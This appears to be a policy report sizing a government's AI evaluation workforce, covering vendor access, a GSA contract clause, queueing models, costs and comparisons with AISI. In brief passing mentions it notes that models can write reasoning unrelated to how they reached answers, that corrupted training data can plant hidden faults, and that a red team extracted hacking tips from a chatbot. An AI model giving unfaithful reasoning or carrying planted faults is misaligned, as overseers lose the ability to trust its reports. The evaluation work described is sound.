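| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers ordinary questions | Which version answered, and how much answers vary over many runs |
| Test account with higher limits | Error rates over thousands of runs of a fixed version | Why a particular answer was wrong |
| Logs and written reasoning | Which files the system opened and which steps it took | Whether the written reasoning is what really produced the answer |
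| Version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when nothing makes it refuse | How well the safeguards work in the product |
| Training information | Whether the model has seen the test questions, and which people or places its data covered | How the finished product behaves |
| Weights | How a fixed copy behaves on the government's own machines, and partly how it works inside | Anything the vendor has built around the model |

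Some models write out their reasoning while working towards an answer. This text can help an evaluator find a mistake quickly, for example if the claims tool wrote that a medical letter from 2024 was from 2019. But a model can write a tidy explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so evaluators should check the reasoning against the log of files and actions.

A version of the model without safeguards is most useful to evaluators looking for dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have planned one. The disability agency has little use for this version because its staff will only use the model with the safeguards on.

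Information about how a model was trained is useful even to an ordinary agency. FEMA's officials, for example, suspected that the damage-assessment model would do worse in unfamiliar regions, and to check this they would need to know which regions its training images came from.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a government that chooses one doesn't have to negotiate for them. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm alert, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open models, whose developers also publish the code and training data. Evaluators can search the training data for test questions only if the model is fully open.

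### What a purchase needs beyond the model

Even an agency with the base model's weights would need access to the whole claims tool, set up as its caseworkers will use it. A vendor might demonstrate the tool with a newer model or a higher token limit than the contract pays for, and the agency would then be testing a better product than the one it bought.

Agencies can already request some of this information. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on language models covers the results of the vendor's own evaluations, according to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025). A vendor that did not develop the model may also have to disclose any controls it added to change the output. The law firm advises such vendors to put the same documentation requirements into their contracts with developers. This would also help agencies, since a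 vendor can't pass on documents it never received.

The agency also needs rights to its own data and to the outputs the system produces from it. GAO reports that FEMA could not share the damage model's outputs with its federal and state partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. A similar gap in the disability agency's contract could stop it from showing the tool's outputs to an independent reviewer.

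Keeping the test cases secret from the vendor is harder when the vendor runs the software. Most of the AI contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, which normally run on somebody else's computers, so every private claim the agency uses as a test passes through them. The contract has to forbid the vendor from keeping, reading or training on the claims. GSA's USAi contracts limit vendors' access to chat data.

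Finally, the agency needs notice of updates, because its test results apply only to the version it tested.

### Matching access to risk

Asking for everything every time would waste the government's bargaining power and put off vendors. The example government could ask for the following:

| Work | Access to ask for |
|---|---|
| Low-tier use case | An ordinary staff account, the vendor's documents, and notice of new features or permissions |
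| Middle-tier use case | A test account with the agency's own settings, and the sources behind each answer |
| High-tier tool | The above, plus full logs, permission to attack the safeguards, access for an independent reviewer, and the old and new versions side by side after an update |
| High-tier agent | The above, plus a log of every action and a test copy of any records system it can change |
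| Base-model release | A test account on a fixed version before agencies switch to it, and the developer's own test results |

The table omits model versions without safeguards because a national institute is better placed to hold them. It also omits weights, which the example government needs only for models it runs on its isolated server.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

CAISI gets access to new models through voluntary agreements, including those it made in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements don't require Congress to pass a law, and a developer that trusts the centre may share a model before release, which a purchasing contract couldn't easily require. But a developer can also decline, or share less than the evaluators want.

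These agreements do little for the disability agency directly, because the centre's access to a base model does not give another agency an account on a benefits tool. Agencies would gain more if the centre could pass on its results, including which version it tested and the limits of those tests.

The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, the most capable ones, but it is hard for a buyer to use. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that many details of the new process were confidential. The White House finalised the framework that month but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. An agency can't cite a document in a contract if its vendors can't read it, and outsiders can't judge how thorough the tests are. There may still be good reasons to keep parts of the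 framework secret, such as tests that a developer could train for.

### The GSA clause

Contracts give an agency firmer access. In late September 2026, GSA issued a clause on language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October.

The clause covers chatbots, agents, office software and similar products if a language model is a material feature and the product handles government data. It therefore covers the claims tool, but apparently not a conventional statistical model that scores claims for fraud. It also excludes AI that a contractor uses only internally. Wiley explains that the clause, when it applies, overrides conflicting terms of service. This could matter a great deal to evaluators if a vendor's standard terms forbid attempts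 to break its safeguards.

| Subject | What the government gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The right to run automated tests on the system as its users have it | The contractor owes only "best efforts" to provide the tools for this |
| Documentation | Guidance and documents where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the system | The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning |
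| Activity records | A summary of intermediate actions, sources, choices of model and access by human reviewers | It covers only what the system does and records |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of a material loss of performance, truthfulness or safeguards | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| Replacement models | Access to the old and new models together for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version | The contractor owes only "reasonable efforts" |
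| Stopping | The right to suspend use at any time | The agency still needs something to use instead |

Most of these details come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's close reading of the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes the government's right to assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase broad enough to include whether a claims tool applies benefit rules correctly.

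The rule on harmful changes gives only limited protection. Suppose a vendor changes how the claims tool searches medical files on 1 March, discovers on 20 March that accuracy has dropped, and tells the agency on 27 March. The vendor has met the deadline, but caseworkers have used the worse version for 26 days. The agency's monitoring might not have caught the drop sooner, since ten claims a month are too few to show a small change in accuracy.

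The period for testing replacements is more useful, and its minimum lengths happen to match the time the example government allows for testing major and minor base-model releases. But agencies also have to re-evaluate their own uses before the old model becomes unavailable. If evaluators can reuse the old tests, each high-tier use needs about 195 of the original 400 hours, excluding later monitoring. Ten such uses would need 1,950 hours. One person has about 140 productive hours in 30 days, so the government would need 14 people working only on this to finish in that time.

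With 61 days, it would need seven. Zava reports that Anthropic gave developers that much notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation dashboard on the same day, so a team that relied on it might have had to rebuild its tests when it needed to run them.

Even the 30 days may not apply when the vendor rents its model from another company, as the maker of the benefits tool does. If that company decides to retire the model, the vendor only has to give notice within five business days of hearing about it and make best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

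### What vendors and others object to

GSA received more than 75 comments on its June draft. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had major problems with the draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the requirement for "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most mentions of those principles from the final version.

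The most important objection for evaluators came from companies that build products on other firms' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that such a company can't compel the model's developer to disclose the steps between a question and an answer. This is true, and a stricter clause would not change it, but might drive smaller companies out of the market and leave agencies buying directly from a few large developers.

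Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause mostly takes this approach, since it applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. That is sensible for privacy, but it leaves a gap in testing. If a vendor runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer never handles the agency's data, so it has no duty under the clause to help an evaluator.

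Vendors also have good reason to worry about secrets and security. Somebody who stole a model's weights could copy years of expensive work and strip out the safeguards. Logs can reveal how a product works, and a rival could train its own model on another model's written reasoning. GSA responded to some of these concerns in June by exempting trade secrets from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

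An agency can often meet these concerns without giving up the evidence. Its reviewer could read the full logs on the vendor's premises and take away only notes, or the vendor could remove its instructions to the model from the logs but keep the list of files the tool opened. An exemption for trade secrets is harder to accept if it covers the only evidence of why the tool refuses claims.

Civil society groups had a different worry about the clause, which still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a significant improvement, but thought an official could still use it to put political pressure on a vendor. An unclear term is also a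 practical problem for evaluators, because two people can't score a test consistently if they disagree about what it measures.

### Two failures of access

FEMA could not require the vendor of its tool for drafting disaster plans to test the tool after award, because officials had used an existing contract that limited the AI terms they could add. Their choice was understandable, because an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, as senior leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO.

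FEMA's department had bought the tool through GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of vendors with pre-agreed prices. GSA planned to add the new clause to that catalogue in November 2026, so a similar purchase should now give the government the right to run its own tests. But the clause doesn't oblige the vendor to do the testing, so FEMA would still have needed people who could.

A government can add a right after the contract is signed. Under GSA's general rules, set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a contracting officer may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which normally means giving the vendor something in return.

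The other failure came from a developer's limits on access, not from a badly written contract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks, still lacked access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after Anthropic released it in April 2026. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Restricting such a model is reasonable, but the agency was an obvious candidate for early access. Without it, staff could not run their own tests of what the model might do to the systems they protect. A larger budget would not have solved this, because Anthropic was not selling the model to everyone who could pay.

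### What missing access costs

Some gaps in access slow testing but don't prevent it. Testing the claims tool takes 1,600 runs: 200 past claims, eight times each. With a test account, an engineer can automate this work, for which the example allows 25 hours. If the agency can use the tool only through its ordinary screen, and staff need three minutes to enter each claim and save the answer, the runs take 80 hours.

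Missing logs also add time. Suppose the tool gets 30 of the 200 claims wrong, and finding the cause of each error takes five minutes with a log but 45 minutes without one, because the evaluator has to change the file bit by bit and try again. That adds 20 hours, which brings the total for the two gaps to 75 hours per evaluation. If both gaps affected all 90 of the government's high-tier tools, they would take up 4.5 FTE a year.

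Other gaps in access reduce confidence however much the agency spends. If the tool makes no serious errors on 200 varied claims, the agency can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.5%. If the vendor allows only 50 claims before the sale and the tool again makes no serious errors, the agency can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6%. More staff could study those 50 answers more carefully, but they could not learn how the tool would handle the other 150 claims.

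Staff can sometimes work around a developer's refusal to share information. If the developer won't disclose its training data, the agency can write new test cases that the model can't have seen. But if nobody recorded which version of the tool handled a claim last March, staff can't find out by testing it now.

### What to settle before signing

An agency has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor. Officials on Maven, a defence programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, told GAO that they gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. GSA also runs reliability tests before it awards multi-year USAi contracts. For a high-tier use, the buyer should agree on these terms:

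1. **The product to test.** The test system has the same model version, settings and token limit that staff will use.
2. **The test account.** It opens before award, can handle the planned number of runs, and comes with a clear rule on who pays for the tokens.
3. **Permission to attack.** Evaluators may try to break the safeguards, whatever the ordinary terms of service say.
4. **Logs.** The contract lists what the system records, for how long and in what format. The agency should ask for a sample during the trial, since the vendor may not yet record what it has promised.
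5. **Private test cases.** The vendor may not read them, keep them or train on them.
6. **Sharing.** The agency may show outputs and results to independent reviewers and other agencies.
7. **Updates.** The vendor gives notice before planned changes, with both versions available for as long as the agency needs to repeat its tests. If another company supplies the model, the vendor shows the agency that company's retirement dates.
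8. **Loss of access.** The contract states what happens if the vendor can't provide the promised access, such as a delay to the update, a lower payment or a free exit.

If a vendor refuses to provide a test account or logs, the agency can still buy the tool for a less serious job, such as finding the right benefit rule, and keep it out of decisions on claims.

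## Adding up the requirement for one government

The example government has about 78 FTE of evaluation work a year and needs about 97 people to do it without long delays. The 78 FTE is the sum of the central estimates of hours, divided by 1,500 hours per FTE.

| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Hours a year | FTE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-tier use case | 120 | 400 | 48,000 | 32.0 |
| Middle-tier use case | 280 | 80 | 22,400 | 14.9 |
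| Low-tier use case | 600 | 4 | 2,400 | 1.6 |
| Base-model release | 40 | 600 | 24,000 | 16.0 |
| Shared tests and routine checks | | | 20,000 | 13.3 |
| **Total** | | | **116,800** | **77.9** |

The figure of 97 people is based on 80% utilisation, meaning that incoming work takes up 80% of the team's full capacity. The think tank IFP estimates the all-in cost of CAISI's technical staff at $350,000 a person per year. At that rate, 97 people cost about $34 million a year. Computing adds about $2 million.

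The figure of $200,000 a person, used earlier to compare staff time with computing, is too low for a whole budget. It would bring the bill to only $19 million. The US nuclear regulator's *Regulatory Analysis* puts a year of staff time at about $243,000 in 2025, and this covers little more than salary and benefits.

The 97 people include subject specialists who already work for the government, whose 130 hours on each high-tier evaluation add up to the work of 13 people. But the total leaves out managers and support staff, who would add 10 people at one for every ten technical staff, or 16 at one for every six.

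The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plans its reviews of medicines in much the same way. It forecasts how many applications of each kind will arrive, multiplies each number by the average hours staff spent on an application of that kind over the past three years, and converts the result into FTE. Eastern Research Group's *Evaluation of FDA Resource Capacity Planning for PDUFA, BsUFA and GDUFA* (2025) found that the forecasts came within 10% of the actual figures every year since the FDA began using the method in fiscal 2021. The example government can't expect to do as well, because FDA staff log their hours and most of the hours in the table above are assumptions.

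A government that needs 97 people may also not be able to hire them. Citeline's *PDUFA Needs More Than 300 Additional FTEs* reports that the FDA's formula called for over 300 more staff for its prescription drug programme in fiscal 2021, but the agency funded only a small fraction of them, partly because it could not hire that fast. The FDA now caps each year's planned staff increase at its largest net gain in the past five years.

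### How many hours a person works

US budget documents define an FTE as 2,088 paid hours in fiscal 2026, including leave. Dividing 116,800 hours by 2,088 gives 56 people, 22 fewer than in the table, because it treats leave as time available for work. OMB's *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025) tells agencies to exclude holidays, sickness, training and other non-work time when they convert a workload into staff.

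Official figures for the remaining hours vary. OMB set 1,776 productive hours in its older rules for comparing the costs of government staff and contractors. A sample calculation in a manual from SSA, the US Social Security agency, gives almost the same number by subtracting 303.5 hours of holidays and leave from 2,080, but it doesn't subtract any training. NRC has used between 1,375 and 1,551 hours since 2010, and 1,481 for 2025. The 1,500 hours assumed in our example is close to NRC's recent figures, and probably suits evaluators better than 1,776 because they have to spend a lot of time keeping up with new models.

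### Why a team needs spare time

Suppose a team can finish at most ten high-tier cases a month, and seven arrive in May and 13 in June. The team runs out of work in May and leaves three cases unfinished in June. Arrivals averaged ten a month, but the team couldn't use its idle time in May on cases that hadn't arrived yet. If arrivals keep averaging ten a month, the team has no spare capacity to reliably clear the backlog, which tends to grow over time.

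The simplest model of this is a single queue in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time:

**average time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)**

Time in the system includes both waiting and evaluation. The example government's 120 high-tier cases a year arrive at an average of ten a month. At 400 hours a case and 125 productive hours per person per month, the formula gives these results:

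| Capacity (cases a month) | Staff | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10.5 | 34 | 95% | 2 months | 20 |
| 11.1 | 36 | 90% | 0.9 months | 9 |
| 12.5 | 40 | 80% | 0.4 months | 4 |
| 14.3 | 46 | 70% | 0.2 months | 2 |

A team that is 90% busy has more than twice as many unfinished cases as one that is 80% busy, and *Queue Nonlinearity* (2026), which explains the formula, warns that managers often think the difference is slight. Going from 34 staff to 40 saves each case an average of seven weeks, but going from 40 to 46 saves only about five days, so it is reasonable to stop at 40, where the team is 80% busy.

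Among other simplifications, the model treats all 40 people as one evaluator who works on one case at a time and finishes each in two or three days. If the staff instead formed five teams, each working on its own case, the average time would be about 0.6 months at a capacity of 12.5 and 2.2 months at 10.5. These times are longer than the model's, but a staff shortage still adds about as much delay.

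The formula also assumes that some cases take far longer than others. If they all took the same time, the wait would halve. The assumption that cases arrive at random also overstates the wait, since an agency usually knows months ahead that it plans to buy something. Green notes in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a chapter on hospitals, that a scanner used only by patients with appointments rarely has a long queue. But the formula describes only a steady flow, and would greatly underestimate the wait in a surge, such as when many agencies have to replace the same model at once.

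Cook describes 80% as a rule of thumb for the point beyond which waits start to climb quickly, but the right target depends on the size of the team. Green shows how badly a fixed target can mislead. By a guideline of 75% occupancy, 117 of 148 maternity units in New York State had too many beds in 1997. But if a unit should make no more than 1% of its patients wait for a bed, 59 had too few. Many of the units were small, and a small unit fills up by chance much more often than a large one with the same average occupancy.

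Applying the 80% figure to all of the example government's work is probably too cautious, because building tests, which takes about 16,500 of the 116,800 hours, can wait for a quiet month. If only the other 100,300 hours needed spare capacity, 84 people could do everything, building tests when there was less other work. The risk is that a busy year leaves no time to build tests, and the next year's evaluations then start without the ones they need. The rest of the calculation uses the original figure of 97 people.

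### What changes the total most

If the government gave all 1,000 use cases a full 400-hour evaluation, it would need 370 people instead of 97, at a cost of about $130 million. Sorting use cases by risk therefore reduces the staff needed more than any other decision in the example.

The next table changes one input at a time. At 80% utilisation, a person does 1,200 hours of evaluation work a year, so every extra 1,200 hours requires one more person.

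| Input (central value) | Favourable value | People | Unfavourable value | People |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hours per high-tier case (400) | 150 | 72 | 1,200 | 177 |
| High-tier cases a year (120) | 60 | 81 | 240 | 129 |
| Hours per middle-tier case (80) | 25 | 85 | 200 | 125 |
| Hours per base-model release (600) | 200 | 84 | 1,500 | 127 |
| Base-model releases a year (40) | 20 | 87 | 80 | 117 |
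| Hours for shared tests and checks (20,000) | 8,000 | 87 | 40,000 | 114 |
| Re-evaluations | Half of the 1,000 cases reuse old tests | 87 | All 1,500 model updates need one | 143 |
| Productive hours per person (1,500) | 1,776 | 82 | 1,375 | 106 |
| Utilisation (80%) | 90% | 87 | 70% | 111 |

In the second row, the cases move to or from the middle tier. The government would need 35 people if the hours for every kind of work were at their low values, and 255 if they were all at their high values. Neither extreme is likely, but the inputs are far too imprecise for a planner to quote 97 without a range.

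The number of hours a high-tier case takes affects the staffing requirement most, changing it by 105 people between the low and high ends of its range. This is partly because the range is so wide, but doubling the hours would also add 40 people, compared with 20 for doubling the number of base-model releases.

Figures from other safety work suggest that 400 hours is at least plausible. *Cost recovery for offshore activities*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives sample times for assessing offshore installations, including 133 hours for a gas installation run from the shore and 281 for a drilling unit with about 90 people on board. The high-tier AI evaluation in the example falls between these at 225 hours, excluding the time to build tests and 18 months of monitoring. The example may allow too little time for monitoring. It allows 70 hours to monitor a use case for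 those 18 months, while a typical HSE inspection takes a team of three about 30 working days in total, or over 200 hours.

Re-evaluations could raise or lower the total. The central estimate counts the full hours for each of the 1,000 cases, even though some are changes to existing uses that evaluators have already tested. If half were such changes, and reusing the old tests saved a third of the work on each, the government would need ten fewer people. But the estimate also assumes that most of the 1,500 model updates a year need only a quick repeat of old tests. If a tenth of them also needed a re-evaluation, at half the hours of an average first evaluation, the team would grow by about five people, or by 45 if all of them did.

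### Ratios for other governments

The simplest ratio is 9.7 evaluators per 100 new or changed use cases, but it is a poor guide for any other government.

One problem is that small governments need more evaluators per use case. In the example, testing base models and building shared tests takes 37 people, however many use cases there are. A government with 100 use cases, a tenth as many, would still face the same 40 model releases, and would need about 43 people if it did all of the work itself. If it could rely entirely on another country's model tests and shared tests, it would need six.

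The mix of uses matters just as much. AI Analytics counts 447 AI uses at the Department of Health and Human Services, two of them high-impact, and 367 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 215 of them high-impact. At 9.7 per 100, the health department would get 43 evaluators and Veterans Affairs 36. But evaluating the high-impact uses alone, at 400 hours each, would take 72 people at Veterans Affairs and less than one at the health department. (This treats the whole inventory as if it arrived in one year, and the health department may well have labelled too few of its uses.)

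Dividing the 97 people by the 120 high-tier cases gives 0.8 evaluators per high-tier case, which is better but still includes all the work on everything else. The most portable version keeps each kind of work separate. At 80% utilisation, one person can do:

- 3 high-tier evaluations a year
- 15 middle-tier evaluations
- 300 low-tier reviews
- 2 base-model evaluations

Another government can multiply these ratios by its own numbers and add its own estimate for shared tests, which take 17 people in the example. The ratios should apply in other countries as long as evaluators do the same work and have similar access and working hours. They don't apply if the labels mean different things. Canada's scheme, for example, covers systems that only support a decision.

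Labels can also change within one country. According to Brookings, 16.5% of the US inventory was labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, when the test was whether the AI controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. In 2025, under the narrower "principal basis" test, 12.3% was labeled high-impact. If 16.5% of the example government's use cases were high-tier, with the extra ones coming from the middle tier, it would need 109 people.

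Evaluators per dollar of AI spending is the least reliable ratio. If the example government spent an assumed $1 billion a year on AI, it would need about ten evaluators per $100 million, and staff and computing would cost 3.6% of its AI spending. A 50% discount from every vendor would double the ratio to about 20, even though the government would have the same systems to test. Discounts on this scale are realistic. GSA's government-wide deals had saved over $1.6 billion by August 2026 (Robles, 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*).

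Government spending on AI is also hard to measure. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts US federal AI contracts at $5.6 billion over three years. ExecutiveGov's *Federal Agencies Spent $7.7B on AI in Past 3 Fiscal Years* cites an earlier report from Deltek, the company behind GovWin IQ, that found $7.7 billion for fiscal 2020 to 2022, 60% of it for research and development. By these counts, average yearly spending fell from about $2.6 billion to $1.9 billion while agencies were reporting many more uses of AI. A planner who relied on spending would have concluded that the government needed fewer evaluators.

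Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts contracts that mention AI in their description. That count would miss the disability agency's claims tool if the contract called it case management software.

### When the total hides a missing skill

The 97 people are no help with a backlog of medical tools if only two of them can judge medical software. Under OMB's older rules for cost comparisons, agencies add up hours "by skill and grade" before converting them into staff, and the same method would work well here.

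Suppose 40 of the example's 120 high-tier cases are medical, and each needs 130 hours from somebody with clinical training, for a total of 5,200 hours a year. Two specialists have 3,000 productive hours between them, enough for 23 cases if they are fully occupied all year. The other 17 cases wait, and the backlog grows by another 17 the following year. Clinical skill is then the binding constraint, the resource that limits how many of these cases the government can evaluate.

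A single agency can need several scarce skills. Government Executive lists two of the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs: one summarises clinical data, and the other detects unusual behaviour on networks and can act on it automatically. A nurse might notice that a summary has left out a drug allergy, but probably wouldn't know whether the network tool could lock staff out of a hospital's computers.

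Small groups of specialists also need more spare time than a large team. Green compares a hospital that has 100 general beds with one that divides 100 beds among ten specialties. Patients at the second hospital will probably wait considerably longer, because a free bed may be the wrong kind. When evaluators are busy 80% of the time, a case waits on average 1.8 times as long as an evaluation takes with two evaluators, but only about a fifteenth as long with 20.

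This makes rounding important. The medical work in the example comes to 3.5 FTE, or 4.3 people at 80% utilisation. The average medical case would wait about six weeks for a specialist if there were four, and about a week if there were five.

The other 80 high-tier cases might cover eight more fields, such as policing and tax, with ten cases in each. One specialist per field would be busy 87% of the time, and cases would wait nearly seven months on average. Two per field would cut the wait to about a week, but each would be idle more than half the year. With two in each of these fields and five in medicine, the government would need 21 subject specialists instead of 13, and about 105 people in all.

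It could avoid most of this extra cost by borrowing specialists from the agencies for a few weeks at a time. A doctor at a veterans' hospital who tests two or three tools a year spends the rest of the time treating patients, so no one is idle. But the hospital has to agree to release the doctor when a tool needs testing, and it may be short of doctors.

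## Comparing the estimate with existing evaluation bodies

The example government needs 97 evaluators, which is close to the number of technical staff at AISI, one of the largest government bodies that test AI. AISI tests about 15 models a year, while the example government has to evaluate 40 base models and 1,000 use cases. The work is so different that a government with a team the size of AISI's could still be unable to test most of what it buys.

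| Body | Size | Main job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | More than 30 models from late 2023 to December 2025 |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, no permanent director in November 2026 | Testing advanced models for national security risks, writing voluntary standards | Had stopped publishing its test reports by August 2026 |
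| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and economists | Supervising the developers of general-purpose models | Mainly legal supervision, so a count of tests would say little |
| Pentagon's operational test office | 46 staff since cuts ordered in May 2025 | Overseeing tests of major military systems | More than 200 programmes on its oversight list |

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up institutes similar to AISI, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Not all of them are as well funded as AISI. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about C$10 million a year.

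### How large AISI is

Published staff numbers for the AI Security Institute (AISI) conflict. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, while the New York Times put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees in May 2026. AISI's own number is probably better, and the newspaper may have counted only technical staff. IFP puts the ratio of technical to support staff at bodies like AISI and METR at 6:1 to 10:1. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would work with 10 to 17 support staff, so AISI probably has at least 110 staff in total.

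The two budget figures are easier to reconcile. AISI puts its annual budget at £66 million, while the newspaper reports £360 million of government backing. The larger figure is presumably a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

AISI therefore spends about £660,000 a year for each technical employee, or $880,000 at the newspaper's exchange rate. That is two and a half times the $350,000 that IFP allows for an American one. High pay doesn't explain the gap, because AISI's staff below senior leadership can earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and 100 salaries at that level would take up only 22% of the budget. The rest has to cover pensions, other staff, offices, computing and outside research, for which AISI has over £15 million in grants to give, although it doesn't say over how many years.

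Budgets are a poor guide to staff numbers, especially for bodies that also fund research elsewhere. For example, dividing AISI's budget by $350,000 per person would give a staff of about 250.

### Output per technical employee

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, a running total since the institute opened. AISI tested 16 in its first year, so it tested at least 14 or so in the next 13 months.

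If 100 technical staff tested 15 models a year, each model would take nearly seven person-years of work. The true figure is lower because AISI was still growing. If it had averaged 50 technical staff over the period, each model would have taken a little over three person-years. The example government allows one person-year (1,500 hours) for a major release and 300 hours for a minor one.

AISI's technical staff do much more than test new models, so this comparison doesn't show that the example's figures are too low. In 2025 they ran a study with over 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people, and worked with Anthropic on the largest study so far of how corrupted training data can plant hidden faults in a model. They also maintain free testing software and run exercises to prepare the government for a crisis. This work takes staff time but doesn't add to the number of models tested.

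A single test can be quick once the methods exist. In spring 2026, AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks on AI systems, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure leaves out the time spent developing the attack, so it is as poor a guide as seven years to the effort an evaluation takes.

METR published nine model reports in 2025, but some took far more work than others, so dividing nine by its number of staff would have the same problem. CAISSI's output has been harder to track since it stopped publishing.

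### Why these institutes can't test most purchases

Suppose AISI finds that a base model refuses to explain how to make anthrax, even under a long automated attack. That result is somewhat reassuring for the disability agency, but testing a base model doesn't test the claims tool itself.

The two kinds of work overlap mostly in base models. At 80% utilisation, testing base-model releases takes 20 of the example government's 97 people. If a national institute did all of that testing and passed on the results, the government would still need the other 77.

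In practice, an institute would save fewer than 20 people, because AISI covers about 15 models a year and the example has 40 releases. If an institute took over only the ten major releases, it would save 12 or 13 people. The government would still have to test those releases for truthfulness and instruction-following, unless the institute added those tests. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times reports, so a purchasing office may never see a result that would help it.

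AISI's staff would be more useful to a purchasing office than its test results. At 80% utilisation, the example's high-tier evaluations need six or seven engineers and security specialists, and an institute like AISI employs many people with those skills. But evaluating benefits software would take them away from work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also couldn't replace the claims specialists.

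The EU AI Office has a similar limitation. It supervises companies that develop general-purpose models and has no general duty to check the tools that a national benefits agency buys. It has more people than AISI has technical staff, but many of them are lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so it can't necessarily run more tests.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is probably the closest existing model for a central office that checks purchases. Congress created the office in 1983 to find out whether ships, aircraft, weapons and other systems work in realistic conditions. It approves the test plans for major programmes and reports on the results, while the armed forces' own test organisations run most of the tests.

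In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test and evaluation office to shrink to 46 people (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader). It had employed 94, plus contractors. The office oversees more than 200 programmes, so each person now follows more than four on average, up from about two. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department. If so, the cut may have done little harm, but someone following four programmes has less time to notice that a test was too easy.

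Most of those programmes are not AI, and a warship takes far longer to test than a claims tool, so the ratio doesn't transfer to the example government, but the division of labour might. Reviewing the evidence and writing the decision takes 35 of the 400 hours in a high-tier evaluation. A central office could do this for all 120 cases with about four people, but only if the agencies had enough staff to spend the other 365 hours per case producing the evidence.

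Civilian agencies have no evaluation body as established. GSA's AI safety team reviews the uses of AI that GSA's own offices propose. GSA also tests leading chat models, but those tests cover only a small part of what other agencies buy.

### What a US centre would cost

IFP's estimate from May 2026 is the most detailed public costing of a government AI evaluation body. IFP started from the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, a policy document from July 2025, gives to CAISSI. It sorted them into four groups and estimated the cost of the staff for each:

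| Work | Cost a year | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing results, working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **149** |

Only 39 of the 149 people would monitor the field and run the tests. Nearly twice as many would develop them.

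The $350,000 comes from a salary of $195,200, the most that the ordinary federal pay scale allowed in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing somebody, based on the ratio in NIST's own budget. It then added support staff, 10% for other overheads, and two further items as shares of the cost of personnel and overheads: 10% for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. The whole calculation comes down to this:

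**total = personnel × 1.10 × 1.18**

A fully equipped centre would cost up to $84 million by this method. A limited one would cost $26 million and could run its core tests on new American and foreign models, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies.

The stated ratios give a total slightly below $84 million. With one support employee for every six technical ones, the $52 million grows to about $79 million, and with one for every ten, to about $74 million. To reach $84 million, the centre would need around 36 support staff, or one for every four other employees. IFP may have allowed for a larger leadership team than its ratios imply. The difference is small compared with the gap between $84 million and what the centre has now.

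### Testing IFP's assumptions

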